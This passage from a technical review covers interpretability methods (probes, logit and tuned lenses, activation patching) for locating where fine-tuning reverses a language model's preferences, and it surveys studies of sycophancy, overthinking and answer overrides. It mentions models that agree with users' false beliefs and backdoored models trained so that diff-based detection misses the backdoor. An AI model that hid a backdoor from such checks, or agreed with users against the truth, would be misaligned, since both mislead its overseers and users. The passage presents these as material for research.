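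$$(Rw)\cdot(Rx)=w\cdot x$$

The model would rank the horse and the kayak just as before, and only the code would have changed.

Smaller rotations are common and often have little effect on a probe. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models to separate harmful requests from harmless ones and applied them unchanged to two fine-tuned successors of each. These probes measured harmfulness, not preference. Fine-tuning rotated the direction between the two classes by 17° to 35°, but on the main test set, the probability that a probe scored a random harmful request above a random harmless one fell by at most 0.011. Under simple assumptions, a probe at an angle $\theta$ to the new direction keeps a fraction $\cos\theta$ of the separation between the classes, or 87% at 30°. In the four successors trained on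 a reasoning model's outputs, the probes kept 88% to 98%.

Tsatsos also found that directions unrelated to harm, such as the one between long and short prompts, rotated by similar amounts, so the angle between an old probe and a new one is poor evidence that training changed a preference. The persona probes from Gemma support this. Their weight vectors were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.09, but they predicted one another's utilities with an average $r$ of about 0.44.

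If rotations of this size weaken the probe's predictions so little, its failure on the Qwen sadist probably reflects a larger change. But the probe's correlation with the sadist's utilities alone cannot show what happened to the Assistant's preferences. If the sadist's middle layers still ranked tasks as the Assistant did, the Assistant's probe would still predict the Assistant's choices but not the sadist's.

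A better test compares the old probe's scores on the edited model with both the old and the new utilities. If the scores match the old utilities, that would suggest the model still computes its original evaluation, as in a late override, whereas a match with the new ones would suggest a mid-layer rewrite. If the scores match neither, the edit may have changed how the model encodes its preferences, and the researcher has to train a new probe.

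### What a new probe can find

A newly trained probe avoids the problem of a changed code, but it may find the old preference even if the edited model no longer uses it. The activations have to represent what the options are, and a probe can predict many utilities from that alone. In the earlier report on Gemma, a probe was trained on the activations of the pre-trained base model, which had not yet learned to act as an assistant. It predicted the finished assistant's utilities with $r$ = 0.63, compared with 0.82 for a probe on the assistant itself. The report's author later commented that a probe on a good text encoder does almost as well as the one on the base model.

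A new probe might also predict an edited model's old utilities even if the model no longer holds the old preference. If such a probe reached $r$ = 0.6 at layer 20, that would be weak evidence that the old preference remains, because a probe on the base model's activations scored similarly for preferences the base model had not been trained to act on. The new probe should at least beat a text encoder trained on the same old utilities.

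A new probe's accuracy can also fall for reasons other than a lost preference. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) trained new probes at every layer of three small models, before and after six kinds of preference training. The probes were trained to predict which of two replies the dataset marked as better, so they measured the dataset's preferences rather than the models' own utilities. Accuracy generally peaked in the early-middle or middle-late layers. DPO trains a model to favour the better reply, yet it made the replies harder for the probes to separate in the Llama and Qwen models. Broad damage to the model is an unlikely explanation for Llama, because its average score on a test of general conversation rose slightly, from 6.33 to 6.45.

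Even a probe that beats every baseline may be reading features that the model doesn't use. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues tested this in *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) with a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They instructed the model to answer factual questions deceptively and split its activations into thousands of features. They then ranked the features by alignment with the probe, and again by how sensitive the margin between "True" and "False" was to each one. The two rankings shared only about 12% of their top features.

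Tiwari and colleagues then removed features from the running model. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% to 27% of answers, partly because they had chosen those features for their influence on the answer. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe was more informative. It flipped only 6% of answers, though it changed the probe's reading far more.

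Small models trained on bracket sequences offer a cleaner case, because researchers can work out exactly what the task requires. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), probes could read three quantities from the activations, including how deeply the brackets were nested and which open bracket had to be closed next. Erasing the nesting depth barely affected performance, but blocking the model's attention to the bracket it had to close made performance collapse.

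## How are the original and edited models compared layer by layer?

The researcher first asks both models about many pairs of outcomes and keeps those where the original model prefers X and the edited model prefers Y. Decoding the margin between X and Y at every layer then gives one curve per model for each pair, and the two curves end on opposite sides of zero. A late override and a mid-layer rewrite differ in the layer at which the curves separate and in which option the edited model's curve favours before that layer.

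### Choosing the pairs and the prompts

Almost any further training reverses some preferences by accident. If the original model picks the horse 52% of the time, a small disturbance can lower this to 48%, and there may be no orderly change inside the model. The researcher should therefore keep only pairs on which the two models have clear and opposite preferences, for instance with a final margin of at least 1 in each model.

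The comparison also needs control pairs that did not flip, on which both models still choose X. Training on thousands of A/B questions could make a model more confident on all such questions, or make the answer letters its top predictions at earlier layers. These changes would also appear on the flipped pairs, and without controls they would look like part of the reversal.

The flipped and unflipped pairs should have final margins of similar size, because a model's final confidence affects the shape of the whole curve. Zhou (2026), in *The Convergence Gap*, handled this problem when comparing the next-token predictions, not the preferences, of six base models and their instruction-tuned versions. The study measured how far the prediction decoded at each layer was from the model's own final prediction. In the late layers, the instruction-tuned models stayed farther from their final predictions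 than the base models did. When Zhou compared only tokens on which both versions ended up about equally confident, a gap of 0.425 nats remained under the logit lens and 0.762 nats under a tuned lens (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

Both models must also read the same tokens. Chat models normally receive text inside a template, a set of markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's. Zhou gave both versions of each model the same text. The late-layer gap was 1.181 nats when only the instruction-tuned version had its template and 0.549 when neither had one, so more than half of the gap depended on the template. An original chat model and its edited version usually share a template, so this is easy to control. Keeping the tokens the same is harder if the models reason in writing before they answer, because their texts soon differ. The researcher then has to give both models the same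 reasoning or ask for the letter immediately.

### One margin from two option orders

Asking in both orders also removes a bias towards one letter from the margin. Write $(A-B)^{l}$ for the logit of "A" minus the logit of "B" at layer $l$, read at the last position before the answer. When X comes first, a positive value favours X. When Y comes first, it favours Y. The margin in favour of X is therefore

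$$m^{l}=\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(A-B)^{l}_{X\text{ first}}-(A-B)^{l}_{Y\text{ first}}\right]$$

Suppose that at layer 20 the value is 3.0 with the horse first and −1.4 with the kayak first. Half the difference between these values is the margin in favour of the horse, ½(3.0 + 1.4) = 2.2. Half their sum is the letter bias, ½(3.0 − 1.4) = 0.8 in favour of "A". Plotting both is useful because an edit could change the bias without changing the preference. The subtraction removes only a bias that is the same in both orders. If the model favours "A" more strongly when "A" is the horse, the extra amount stays in the margin and looks like a preference.

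At the last layer, the logit lens should reproduce the model's output exactly. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) checks this for every prompt. The check takes almost no compute and catches programming errors such as applying the final normalisation twice.

### Three measures and a worked example

The *divergence layer* compares the two models. It is the first layer at which their margins differ by more than a threshold $\tau$ set in advance:

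$$\left|m^{l}_{\text{edited}}-m^{l}_{\text{original}}\right|>\tau$$

The other two measures describe one model at a time. *Commit depth* is the last relative depth (the layer number divided by the number of layers) at which the margin has the opposite sign to the final margin. The *mid-layer dip* is the largest margin, within a set range of middle layers, in favour of the answer that loses at the final layer. Both measures come from Deng's study, which uses the layers from 25% to 90% of the model's depth for the dip.

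Here is an invented example with 32-layer models, read at every fourth layer from layer 8. Positive margins favour X, the old choice.

| Layer | Original | Edited, late override | Edited, mid-layer rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 12 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 16 | 1.5 | 1.4 | −0.5 |
| 20 | 2.2 | 2.1 | −1.6 |
| 24 | 2.8 | 1.6 | −2.3 |
| 28 | 3.0 | −0.8 | −2.7 |
| 32 | 3.1 | −2.9 | −2.9 |

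The two edited models end with the same margin. With a threshold of 0.5, the measures are:

| Measure | Original | Late override | Mid-layer rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence layer | (reference) | 24 | 16 |
| Commit depth | 0 | 24/32 = 0.75 | 12/32 = 0.375 |
| Mid-layer dip (layers 8–28) | 0 | 2.1 | 0.2 |

The late override is only 0.1 away from the original at layer 20, but 1.2 away at layer 24. The rewrite is 0.4 away at layer 12 and 2.0 away at layer 16. The original never leans towards Y, so its commit depth and dip are both zero.

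The dip separates the two edits most clearly. A margin of 2.1 gives X about 89% of the two options' combined probability, while a margin of 0.2 gives it 55%, which is close to indifference. Commit depth does not reflect this difference in size. The rewrite's commit depth of 0.375 depends entirely on that weak lean at layer 12, and a little noise could change it. Reading every fourth layer also limits precision. The override changes sign between layers 24 and 28, so its true commit depth could be from 0.75 to 0.84.

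The divergence layer depends on the threshold. At 0.3 instead of 0.5, the rewrite would diverge at layer 12, while the override would still diverge at layer 24. A fixed threshold is also easier to exceed at late layers, because margins tend to grow with depth. A gap of 0.5 is most of the original's margin at layer 12, but only about a sixth of it at layer 32. One solution is to set a separate threshold for each layer from the unflipped pairs, such as the gap that only 5% of them exceed.

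All three measures should be computed for each pair before averaging. If half of the flipped pairs followed the override curve and half the rewrite curve, the average would be 0.45 at layer 16, 0.25 at layer 20 and −0.35 at layer 24. That would look like a gradual change across the middle layers, though no individual pair would show one.

### Deng's difference-in-differences

Deng faced a similar bias problem with words instead of letters. The lens may favour one answer word over another simply because it is more common. Deng wrote 278 pairs of contexts that differ only in a detail that reverses the right answer, such as a negation, and that share the same two candidate answers. The measure is the difference between the margins in contexts $a$ and $b$:

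$$\mathrm{DiD}(l)=\mathrm{margin}_a(l)-\mathrm{margin}_b(l)$$

If the lens adds 1.0 to one word's score in both contexts, the subtraction removes it. Deng computes commit depth and the dip from the resulting difference, so a dip in that study is a lean towards the wrong answer to a question about a stated situation. For an edited preference, a dip would be a lean towards the old option, though neither option is wrong.

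The margin $m^{l}$ defined above is half of a difference-in-differences in which the order of the options changes. Without the factor of ½, a dip of 2.1 on the scale of the worked example would be 4.2.

*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) shows that a raw comparison of two words can badly mislead. The paper used the logit lens on a language model connected to an image reader and compared the scores of "dog" and "cat". In images with no dog, "dog" outscored "cat" on the parts that showed a cat until about layer 45. Someone looking only at pictures of dogs would have concluded that the model recognised them early. The paper corrects for this by subtracting how often "dog" outscores "cat" on cats from how often it does so on dogs.

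### Whose lens should read the edited model?

Each model has its own unembedding and, with tuned lenses, its own set of trained corrections. The researcher can therefore read both models with the original's lens, both with the edited model's lens, or each with its own.

For the logit lens, the choice makes no difference if training left the unembedding and the final normalisation unchanged. For example, Mazeika and colleagues froze the unembedding in the citizen-assembly experiment. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) show in *Learning to Read Out* that the choice can matter when the unembedding changes. They took the final vector for "The keys to the cabinet" from an early training checkpoint of Pythia-1B. The vector favoured the incorrect "is" when decoded with that checkpoint's own unembedding, but "are" when decoded with the finished model's.

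If $h$ is the normalised vector and $w$ is the unembedding's vector for one token, the change in the token's logit between two models has three parts:

$$\Delta(h\cdot w)=\Delta h\cdot w+h\cdot\Delta w+\Delta h\cdot\Delta w$$

The first part comes from the model's vector, the second from the unembedding, and the third from both changing together. To separate them, He and colleagues swap unembeddings. Applied to an edited preference, this means decoding the vectors of model $s$ with the unembedding of model $r$:

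$$m^{(s,r)}=h^{(s)}\cdot\left(w_A^{(r)}-w_B^{(r)}\right)$$

Suppose the edited model's vector has a margin of −1.6 under its own unembedding and 2.0 under the original model's. The vector still favours X under the original unembedding, so the apparent reversal comes from the edited unembedding.

Swapping unembeddings is also a problem because the two may use different coordinates. On sentences like the one about the keys, the finished model's unembedding raised the accuracy of the early vectors from 80% to 92.5%. When He and colleagues first rotated it to match the early unembedding as closely as possible, accuracy was only 56.6%. The early vectors came from checkpoints in early pre-training, when the unembedding changes quickly. Later in training, each checkpoint's own unembedding or a neighbouring one read its vectors best, so this problem is probably much smaller in fine-tuning.

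With tuned lenses, the choice between one shared lens and a separate lens for each model matters even when the unembedding is frozen. Suppose training changed only the last eight of 32 layers, so the two models have identical vectors at layer 20. A shared lens must give identical readings there, but separate lenses may not, because the edited model's lens may have learned to predict the swap that happens in the later layers. The curves would then differ at layer 20, and a late override would look like a mid-layer rewrite.

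Using the edited model's lens for both models removes this false difference, but the edited model's dip still disappears if that lens has learned the swap. The original model's lens was not trained on the edited model, so it is the best single choice for finding an old preference. But like an old probe, it can fail if fine-tuning changed the coordinates of the middle layers. It may then show a difference between two identical preferences or hide a real one.

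Some evidence suggests that this risk is small. Belrose and colleagues trained a tuned lens on LLaMA 13B and applied its corrections to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA, using Vicuna's own unembedding. On text resembling LLaMA's training data, the transferred lens was at worst 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's final output than a lens trained on Vicuna. On a set of conversations, the two lenses did not differ significantly. Like the earlier tests of the tuned lens, these tests did not check the margin between two letters.

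It is safest to report results from more than one lens, because if the divergence layer moves from 24 to 16 when the lens changes, its position is not a finding about the model. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) studied an instruction-tuned Gemma model whose published lens came from the base model. They fitted a new lens on the instruction-tuned model for their main results and kept the base model's lens as a second reading.

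### Decoding the difference itself

Another procedure subtracts the original model's vector from the edited model's at the same layer and token, then decodes the difference. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) does this on the first few tokens of unrelated text, using the logit lens and a patchscope. The output is a ranked list of tokens that the training promoted, which can reveal changes that a margin between "A" and "B" would miss. For example, if the edited model now treats "which would you prefer?" as a question about the public, the list might include words like "citizens".

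The method is easy to defeat, though, when it is used on unrelated text. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested it on models with backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger in the prompt switches on. When they penalised a model during training for departing from the original on ordinary inputs, the words associated with the backdoor fell far down the list. Mazeika and colleagues used a similar penalty on general text, so a researcher studying their model would have to measure the differences on the preference questions themselves.

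### Deng's checks on the dip

The dip could be an artefact of the lens, so Deng measured it in other ways. The dip shrank with a tuned lens trained on questions like the test questions, but returned with one trained on general text. Deng concludes that the first lens had learned the phenomenon and showed the eventual output instead of the dip, a bias that *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) also describes.

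This explanation is plausible, but the two lenses alone don't prove it. The lens trained on general text might have restored the dip because it fit these unusual questions poorly. Chlenski and colleagues also trained their tuned lenses on questions from the test domain, but their check measured agreement between models, which could remain high even if a lens erased the dip from every model.

Deng's stronger check, which used a patchscope, showed that the middle-layer vectors did push the model towards the wrong answer in Qwen2.5 models with at least 3 billion parameters. In Llama-3-8B, the logit lens showed a dip of 0.72, but the patchscope showed one of only 0.023, about a thirtieth as large.

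Some shrinkage is normal, since a vector may have less influence in an unfamiliar prompt, but the amount differs between models. On one set of 142 questions, before Deng did any training, the logit lens gave dips of 0.49 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.72 for Llama-3-8B, while the patchscope gave 0.13 and 0.05. Which model has the larger dip therefore depends on the method, and Deng uses only the patchscope to compare model families.

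An original model and its edited version are far more alike than Llama and Qwen, so the lens should distort them in more similar ways. But the edited model's late layers might still reverse the old preference inside a patchscope. The researcher can reduce this risk by copying the edited model's vectors into the original model, whose late layers don't reverse that preference.

Results also differ between other kinds of lens, sometimes by many layers. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, replaces the skipped layers with a matrix describing how small changes at one layer affect the final vector on average. Some questions require an unstated intermediate step, such as working out that Dallas is in Texas. *MicroLens* (2026) reports that this step became readable at layer 7 with the J-lens and at layer 22 with the logit lens, in the same model. More elaborate lenses are not always better. *Predicting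 Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) used lenses to choose which layer to steer in Gemma-2-2B. The logit lens identified the best layer, or one nearly as good, for four of five kinds of task, while the tuned lens did so for only one.

### When the letters appear late

*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) used probes on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B to separate the choice of an option from the choice of its letter. The questions were school science questions with four options, so the "winner" was the correct answer rather than a preferred outcome.

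Researchers used probes to read the vectors at the line break after the last option and at the tokens that introduce the answer. To test whether the probes detected the winning option or its letter, they shuffled the letters and left the options in place. At the line break, the probes could still find the winner's position in the middle layers, but they couldn't find its new letter at any layer. Just before the answer, the letter became readable in the late layers, while the position became hard to read. So a model may have picked an option well before a lens on "A" and "B" shows the choice.

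The early signal may not drive the answer. When Wong and colleagues changed the vector at the line break along the directions their four-way probe used, the answer hardly changed, whereas the same kind of change at the final position controlled it.

Even at the final position, a letter's score can rise late. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) patched vectors between prompts with different correct letters in Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, and found that layer 24 played the main part in choosing the letter. Under the logit lens, the letter's score made its largest jumps later, at layers 26 and 29. When the labels were Q, Z, R and X instead of A to D, Olmo and Qwen 2.5 1.5B sometimes gave high scores to A to D at first and switched to the labels in the prompt only in a late layer. A study of preferences should therefore use familiar letters.

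A rewrite can look like an override when the option letters become readable only in late layers. Suppose training changed how the model evaluates the options at layer 12, but the letters become readable only at layer 24. Both models' curves would stay near zero until layer 24 and separate there, giving the same divergence layer as the override in the worked example. The dip would be about 0, compared with 2.1 for the override. A late divergence layer is therefore evidence for a late override only if the edited model's middle layers visibly favour the old option.

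But the lack of a dip in the letters doesn't rule out an override. Ni and Zou found this out by testing a known override, in which a coordinator told a model which letter to report, whatever its own answer was. At a layer chosen in advance, their reading ranked the model's own letter first in 0 of 1,000 cases. They then stopped using letters and looked for an unstated step in the model's reasoning, such as "Spain" in a question about the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família stands.

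### Letters compared with full phrases

Deng tested an alternative on 96 pairs of short everyday scenarios, scoring answers in three ways: by letting the model write freely, by having it choose between the letters, and by comparing the total log-probability of each option's full text. Llama-8B's accuracy rose from 54% with free writing to 85% with full-text scoring, while Qwen-7B's rose from 69% to 72%. Many of Llama's errors evidently came from the answer format.

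The dips were also about five times larger with full phrases (1.15 and 0.98 in the two models) than with letters (0.19 and 0.22). Part of the difference may be arithmetic, because a phrase's score adds up several tokens. Better evidence comes from a test in which Deng weakened the contributions of the last 15% of layers in Qwen-7B and counted how many answers changed. When Deng used phrases for both the dip and the answer, 48% of answers changed in the third of questions with the largest dips, and none in the third with the smallest. With free writing, the figures were 50% and 36%, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.24). With the letter readout, failures were concentrated on questions with *small* phrase dips, which suggests that they came from a weak link between options and letters.

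For preferences over outcomes, scoring the phrases "a horse" and "a kayak" introduces a new bias, since one phrase may be more common. Swapping the order of the options does not remove this bias, because the words stay the same, but reversing the question might. If $p$ is the preference for the horse and $c$ is the advantage of its wording, "Which would you prefer?" should give a margin of $p+c$ and "Which would you rather avoid?" a margin of $-p+c$. Half the difference between these margins is $p$. This assumes that the edited model treats the two questions as opposites, which the researcher has to check from its answers, especially if training used only one wording.

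### Controls for a sound study

Unflipped pairs show how training affected other questions, but not what would have happened to the flipped pairs without a change of preference. Estimating that requires a second fine-tuned model, trained on the same questions for the same number of steps, with the original model's own choices as the targets. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained such a control for each of their backdoored models, using the same prompts with normal answers. When they had compared each backdoored model only with its original, two results looked like successful detections, but the controls showed that they were not. One method, for example, ranked the trigger highly in the backdoored model but just as highly in a control that had no backdoor.

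An ordinary curve can also look odd without a comparison from the same model. *STEAM* (2025) edited facts stored in a model and used the logit lens to compare the new answers with facts the model already held. The probability of an ordinary fact rose gradually over the layers, whereas that of an edited fact rose sharply from the middle layers. For preferences, the comparison would be with pairs on which the original model already preferred Y by a similar final margin. If those curves also turn towards Y only at layer 26, a late turn in the edited model is not unusual.

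The study should include an edit whose location is known. The simplest way to make one is to freeze all but the last few layers and train those to reverse the preference. The earlier layers are then identical to the original model's, so they still carry the original preference to whatever extent they did before. If the chosen lens shows no sign of that preference in the middle layers of this model, it could not have detected a late override in any other model.

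The researcher also has to set the threshold, the range of layers and the lens before looking at the test pairs, because each can change the result. Ni and Zou chose theirs using separate questions and recorded them in advance, but they still had to revise the rules between models. In Qwen3.6-27B, their first layer-selection rule picked only layer 62 of 64, where both of their lenses gave the same reading, so they wrote a new one before running the test. They documented the changes, so readers can judge how much the results depend on them.

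Finally, the hundreds of pairs are not independent observations. In the citizen-assembly data, each outcome appears in about 68 questions, so a change in how the model values a kayak could flip dozens of pairs at once. Confidence intervals should therefore come from resampling outcomes, not pairs. The edit should also be repeated with different random seeds, because two training runs on the same data could change different layers. Deng used several seeds for one experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model and a single seed for the rest, including the comparison of a late patch with a mid-layer rewrite.

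## Do models form one answer early and overturn it late?

A late override of a trained preference is plausible only if a model's late layers can reverse an answer that its middle layers favour. Researchers have looked for such reversals by giving ordinary models prompts that pull them away from their usual answer, for instance with false examples, a user's mistaken opinion or a ban on a certain word. Nearly all of this work measured answers to factual or logical questions, not preferences over outcomes.

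### False examples

The best-known experiment comes from Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*. They used few-shot prompts, which show a model several labelled examples before the one it has to label. A prompt might contain forty sentences labelled "Positive" or "Negative", then an unlabelled one. They kept all the labels correct in some prompts and consistently swapped them in others, so that every positive sentence was labelled "Negative" and vice versa.

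They tested eleven models on fourteen datasets for tasks such as judging sentiment, detecting hate speech and sorting texts by topic. With forty examples, swapped labels lowered the accuracy of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, by 28 percentage points. On datasets with more than two classes, GPT-J chose the label that fitted the false pattern more often than the other labels, so its errors were not just random.

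Halawi and colleagues then used the logit lens to measure accuracy at every layer. Because a lens can favour one label on every input, they counted a two-class answer as correct when the right label's probability was above its own median for the dataset. In the early layers, accuracy was similar with correct and swapped labels. After what they call a critical layer, accuracy kept rising with correct labels but fell with swapped ones. In GPT-J, this split came between layers 13 and 14 of 28 on all but two datasets. They named the decline "overthinking" because stopping the model early gave better answers.

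Stopping GPT-J after layer 16 raised its average accuracy with swapped labels from 37.4% to 47.7%. To find out which part of the late layers lowered accuracy, Halawi and colleagues also removed only the attention heads (parallel units in an attention block, each reading from its own selection of earlier positions) or only the feed-forward blocks. The table gives average accuracy with swapped labels; standard errors are about 1.5 points.

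| Model | Whole model | No late layers | No late attention heads | No late feed-forward blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.7% | 47.6% | 38.0% |
| GPT2-XL | 42.0% | 44.6% | 46.1% | 42.9% |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 46.1% | 44.4% | 44.8% |

In GPT-J, almost all of the effect comes from the late attention heads. The effect is smaller in GPT2-XL, and in GPT-NeoX it is within the margin of error.

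Even in GPT-J, the late layers account for less than half of the harm from swapped labels. When stopped after layer 16, the model scored 64.0% with correct labels, 16 points more than with swapped labels. The gap for the whole model was 28 points. The middle layers favoured the right answer more often than the output did, but the false examples had already affected them.

Halawi and colleagues traced part of the late effect to what they call false induction heads. One of their test prompts labelled vegetables as "sport". When the model reached the new item "beet", such a head attended to the label "sport" after "tomato", "garlic" and "kale", and raised that label's score. To find these heads, the researchers scored each head by its attention to the labels of examples from the same class as the new item, minus its attention to the labels of other examples. The five highest-scoring heads in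 GPT-J raised the false label's logit by 6.5 more than the correct label's, while the difference was about zero for random sets of five heads.

Silencing those five heads closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap on average and reduced accuracy only slightly when the labels were correct. This is good evidence that the heads cause part of the problem, because Halawi and colleagues chose them using only the vegetable prompts and then tested them on the fourteen other datasets. The heads are mostly in later layers, perhaps because a model has to identify beet and kale as members of the same class before it can copy the label from one to the other.

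Two further results limit what we can conclude. Stopping at the critical layer also improved accuracy on most datasets when the labels were correct, so late layers can lower accuracy even without false examples to copy. When the researchers replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" on one dataset, the middle layers did no better than chance when the examples were false. The answers in the main experiment evidently depended on what the label words normally mean. In a forced choice between a horse and a kayak, the letters "A" and "B" have no such meaning, so the lens might not show a similar early answer.

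*Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) also reports overthinking on all of its tasks. On most of its datasets, stopping early beat running the full model when the prompt contained harmful context.

### Examples that all have the same label

*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) reports a much sharper reversal. Liu gave models eight examples all labeled "cat", followed by a description of a dog, such as "barks, fetches sticks". Six models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters gave the right answer at most 12% of the time, compared with 51% to 86% when the examples had balanced labels.

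The logit lens showed the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B favouring "dog" over "cat" on nearly 100% of the test items at layers 9 to 11, but on 0% by layer 14. Liu concludes that the model first encodes the correct answer and then overrides it.

The curve is consistent with a late override, but a biased lens could also explain it. Liu scored only descriptions of dogs, so a lens that favoured "dog" on every input would also have reached 100%. The balanced prompts give some reason to suspect this. Their readings were also near 100% at layers 9 to 11 and fell to 49% by the end, although they had no one-sided labels to override the answer. Liu argues that comparing the two kinds of prompt cancels any bias in the lens. That holds for the difference between the two curves, but not for the claim that the middle layers had the right answer. Reading the same layers on descriptions of cats would help to show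 whether the lens favours "dog" whatever the input.

Liu also used activation patching, which does not depend on a lens. Copying attention outputs from a balanced prompt into the matching all-"cat" prompt at layers 7, 9, 10, 14 and 15 of Llama-3.2-1B restored 89% of the lost probability of "dog", so the labels do act through these layers. Patching only layers 9, 14 and 15 restored 42%. Layers 7, 9 and 10 come before the decoded answer starts to fall, so the identical labels must have begun to influence the final position while the lens still showed "dog" in the lead.

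Liu doubts that false induction heads can explain the collapse. When the eight examples used a mix of five nonsense words as labels, four models gave those words 42% to 67% of the total probability and "dog" less than 0.2%, even though there was no single false label to copy. Liu proposes that models treat the labels they have seen as a complete list of permitted answers. If so, the late layers may be restricting which words the model can output, without re-evaluating the animal.

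### A user's mistaken opinion

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven models multiple-choice exam questions and added a wrong opinion, such as "I believe the right answer is B". On average, the models agreed with it 63.7% of the time.

Wang and colleagues then applied the logit lens to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. They rescaled the four options' logits at each layer so that the lowest was 0 and the highest was 1. Up to layer 10, neither the correct answer nor the user's answer had a clear advantage. Between about layers 16 and 19, the correct answer pulled ahead if the prompt contained no opinion, and the user's answer pulled ahead if it contained one.

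They call this an override of learned knowledge, but in their curves the correct answer has no earlier lead for the late layers to reverse. They write that the model "never establishes a strong preference for the correct answer" once the user has stated an opinion. An edited model with the same pattern would have a late divergence layer and almost no mid-layer dip.

The patching experiment doesn't show where the change begins. Swapping vectors between prompts with and without the user's opinion changed how often the model agreed with the user. But in Llama the swap was at layer 32, just before the unembedding, where replacing the vector replaces the answer no matter which layer produced it.

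Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, tested the same model on questions that it answered correctly without the user's opinion but wrongly with it. They copied the final position's vector from the run without the opinion into the run with it, at each layer in turn. This patching began to restore the correct answer from about layer 12, although the lens again showed no clear answer until layer 16. The opinion seems to reach the final position first and then bias the answer as it forms.

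For comparison, they wrote prompts that contained no opinion and swapped the letters of two options. Copying vectors into these prompts changed the answer only from layer 17 onwards. We can infer from this when the model has chosen a letter, but it may have chosen an option earlier. The text of the correct option stayed in the same place, so a vector that encoded only its content or position would not have changed the answer.

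Chen and colleagues found stronger evidence by removing a small set of attention heads before layer 17. This greatly reduced agreement with the user's wrong opinion but barely lowered accuracy on plain questions. Probes on these heads' outputs could read the user's answer well, but not the correct answer. The user's opinion also arrived early in Mistral and Gemma models, though more heads carried it.

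By contrast, when the user only asked "Are you sure?" after a correct answer, a separate set of heads suppressed the original answer and promoted a new one. This is closer to an override, but the original answer was already in the conversation, so the heads were not necessarily reversing a lean in the middle layers.

A probe can help show whether an answer has faded or been replaced by another. *Not Just RLHF* (2026), which studies sycophancy among several interacting models, trains a probe to read the correct letter from four options on ordinary prompts, then applies it to prompts that put pressure on the model. Accuracy near 25%, the chance level, would suggest that pressure had weakened the signal, while accuracy below 25% would suggest that the vectors now pointed to a wrong answer. For a choice between two outcomes, the threshold would be 50%.

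### Can a model register an error and still agree?

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, defends a version of the override account. In twelve open models, Pandey found a small set of attention heads that respond to false statements, whether the model is judging an isolated claim or a user is asserting it. Silencing these heads in Gemma-2-2B raised agreement with users' false beliefs from 28% to 81% but hardly changed accuracy at judging facts (69% before, 70% after).

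These heads clearly help the model resist a mistaken user. But the increase comes from prompts on which the model had resisted, so by itself it doesn't show that the model detected the error in the 28% of cases where it agreed anyway. A model can also detect that a claim is false without favouring a particular alternative, so Pandey's signal could be present in the middle layers even if the correct answer is never favoured there, as in the curves from Wang and colleagues.

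The pattern may also depend on model size. In a logit-lens check on three models, Pandey found that the excess signal in the middle layers shrank from 127% in Gemma-2-2B to 0% in Llama-3.1-70B. When models agreed with opinions on contested claims, which have no correct answer, many of the heads involved in factual sycophancy were also active but wrote in a nearly perpendicular direction. Findings about factual sycophancy may therefore not carry over to preferences.

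### When the model reasons before answering

*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes about 3,000 questions without a right answer, such as whether to report a colleague who uses company resources for a personal project. These questions are closer to preferences over outcomes than exam questions are. Models were more likely to adopt a suggested answer on them than on factual questions.

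Feng and colleagues trained tuned lenses for three open models on general text. They measured the margin between the option the model chose without a suggestion and the option the prompt suggested. In Qwen2.5-7B with no suggestion in the prompt, the margin stayed near zero through the early and middle layers and then rose sharply. With a suggestion, the last layer already favoured the suggested option before the model wrote anything. The other two models behaved similarly. Faults in the logit lens therefore do not fully explain why answers appear late in the sycophancy studies, although a tuned lens also misses an option that the model has not yet connected to its letter.

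When the prompt attributed a wrong answer to a Stanford professor and Qwen2.5-7B had to reply immediately, it adopted that answer on 84% of the factual questions it had originally answered correctly. When it reasoned in writing first, the rate fell to 21%. To track the model's preference as it reasoned, Feng and colleagues divided the reasoning into ten parts. After each part, they added the words that introduce the answer and measured the margin. On some questions the preference moved from the suggested option back to the original one, and on others it moved the opposite way.

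Part of this result follows from how they grouped the questions. One group, for instance, contained cases where the model adopted the suggestion when it answered immediately but not after reasoning, so the margin was almost bound to change sign. The new finding is that the lean shifted gradually as the text grew. The reasoning also rarely mentioned the suggestion when the model moved away from it. An edited model that reasons before answering could likewise start with the old preference and shift to the new one over several sentences. The middle and late layers might then both favour the new option at the final answer position.

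### A forbidden word

*Semantic Gravity Wells* comes closer to showing a reversal in the last layers. It studies instructions such as "Do not use the word Paris" in questions whose natural answer is the forbidden word. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct used the forbidden word in 5% of samples when it was an unlikely answer to begin with, and in 44% when it was very likely.

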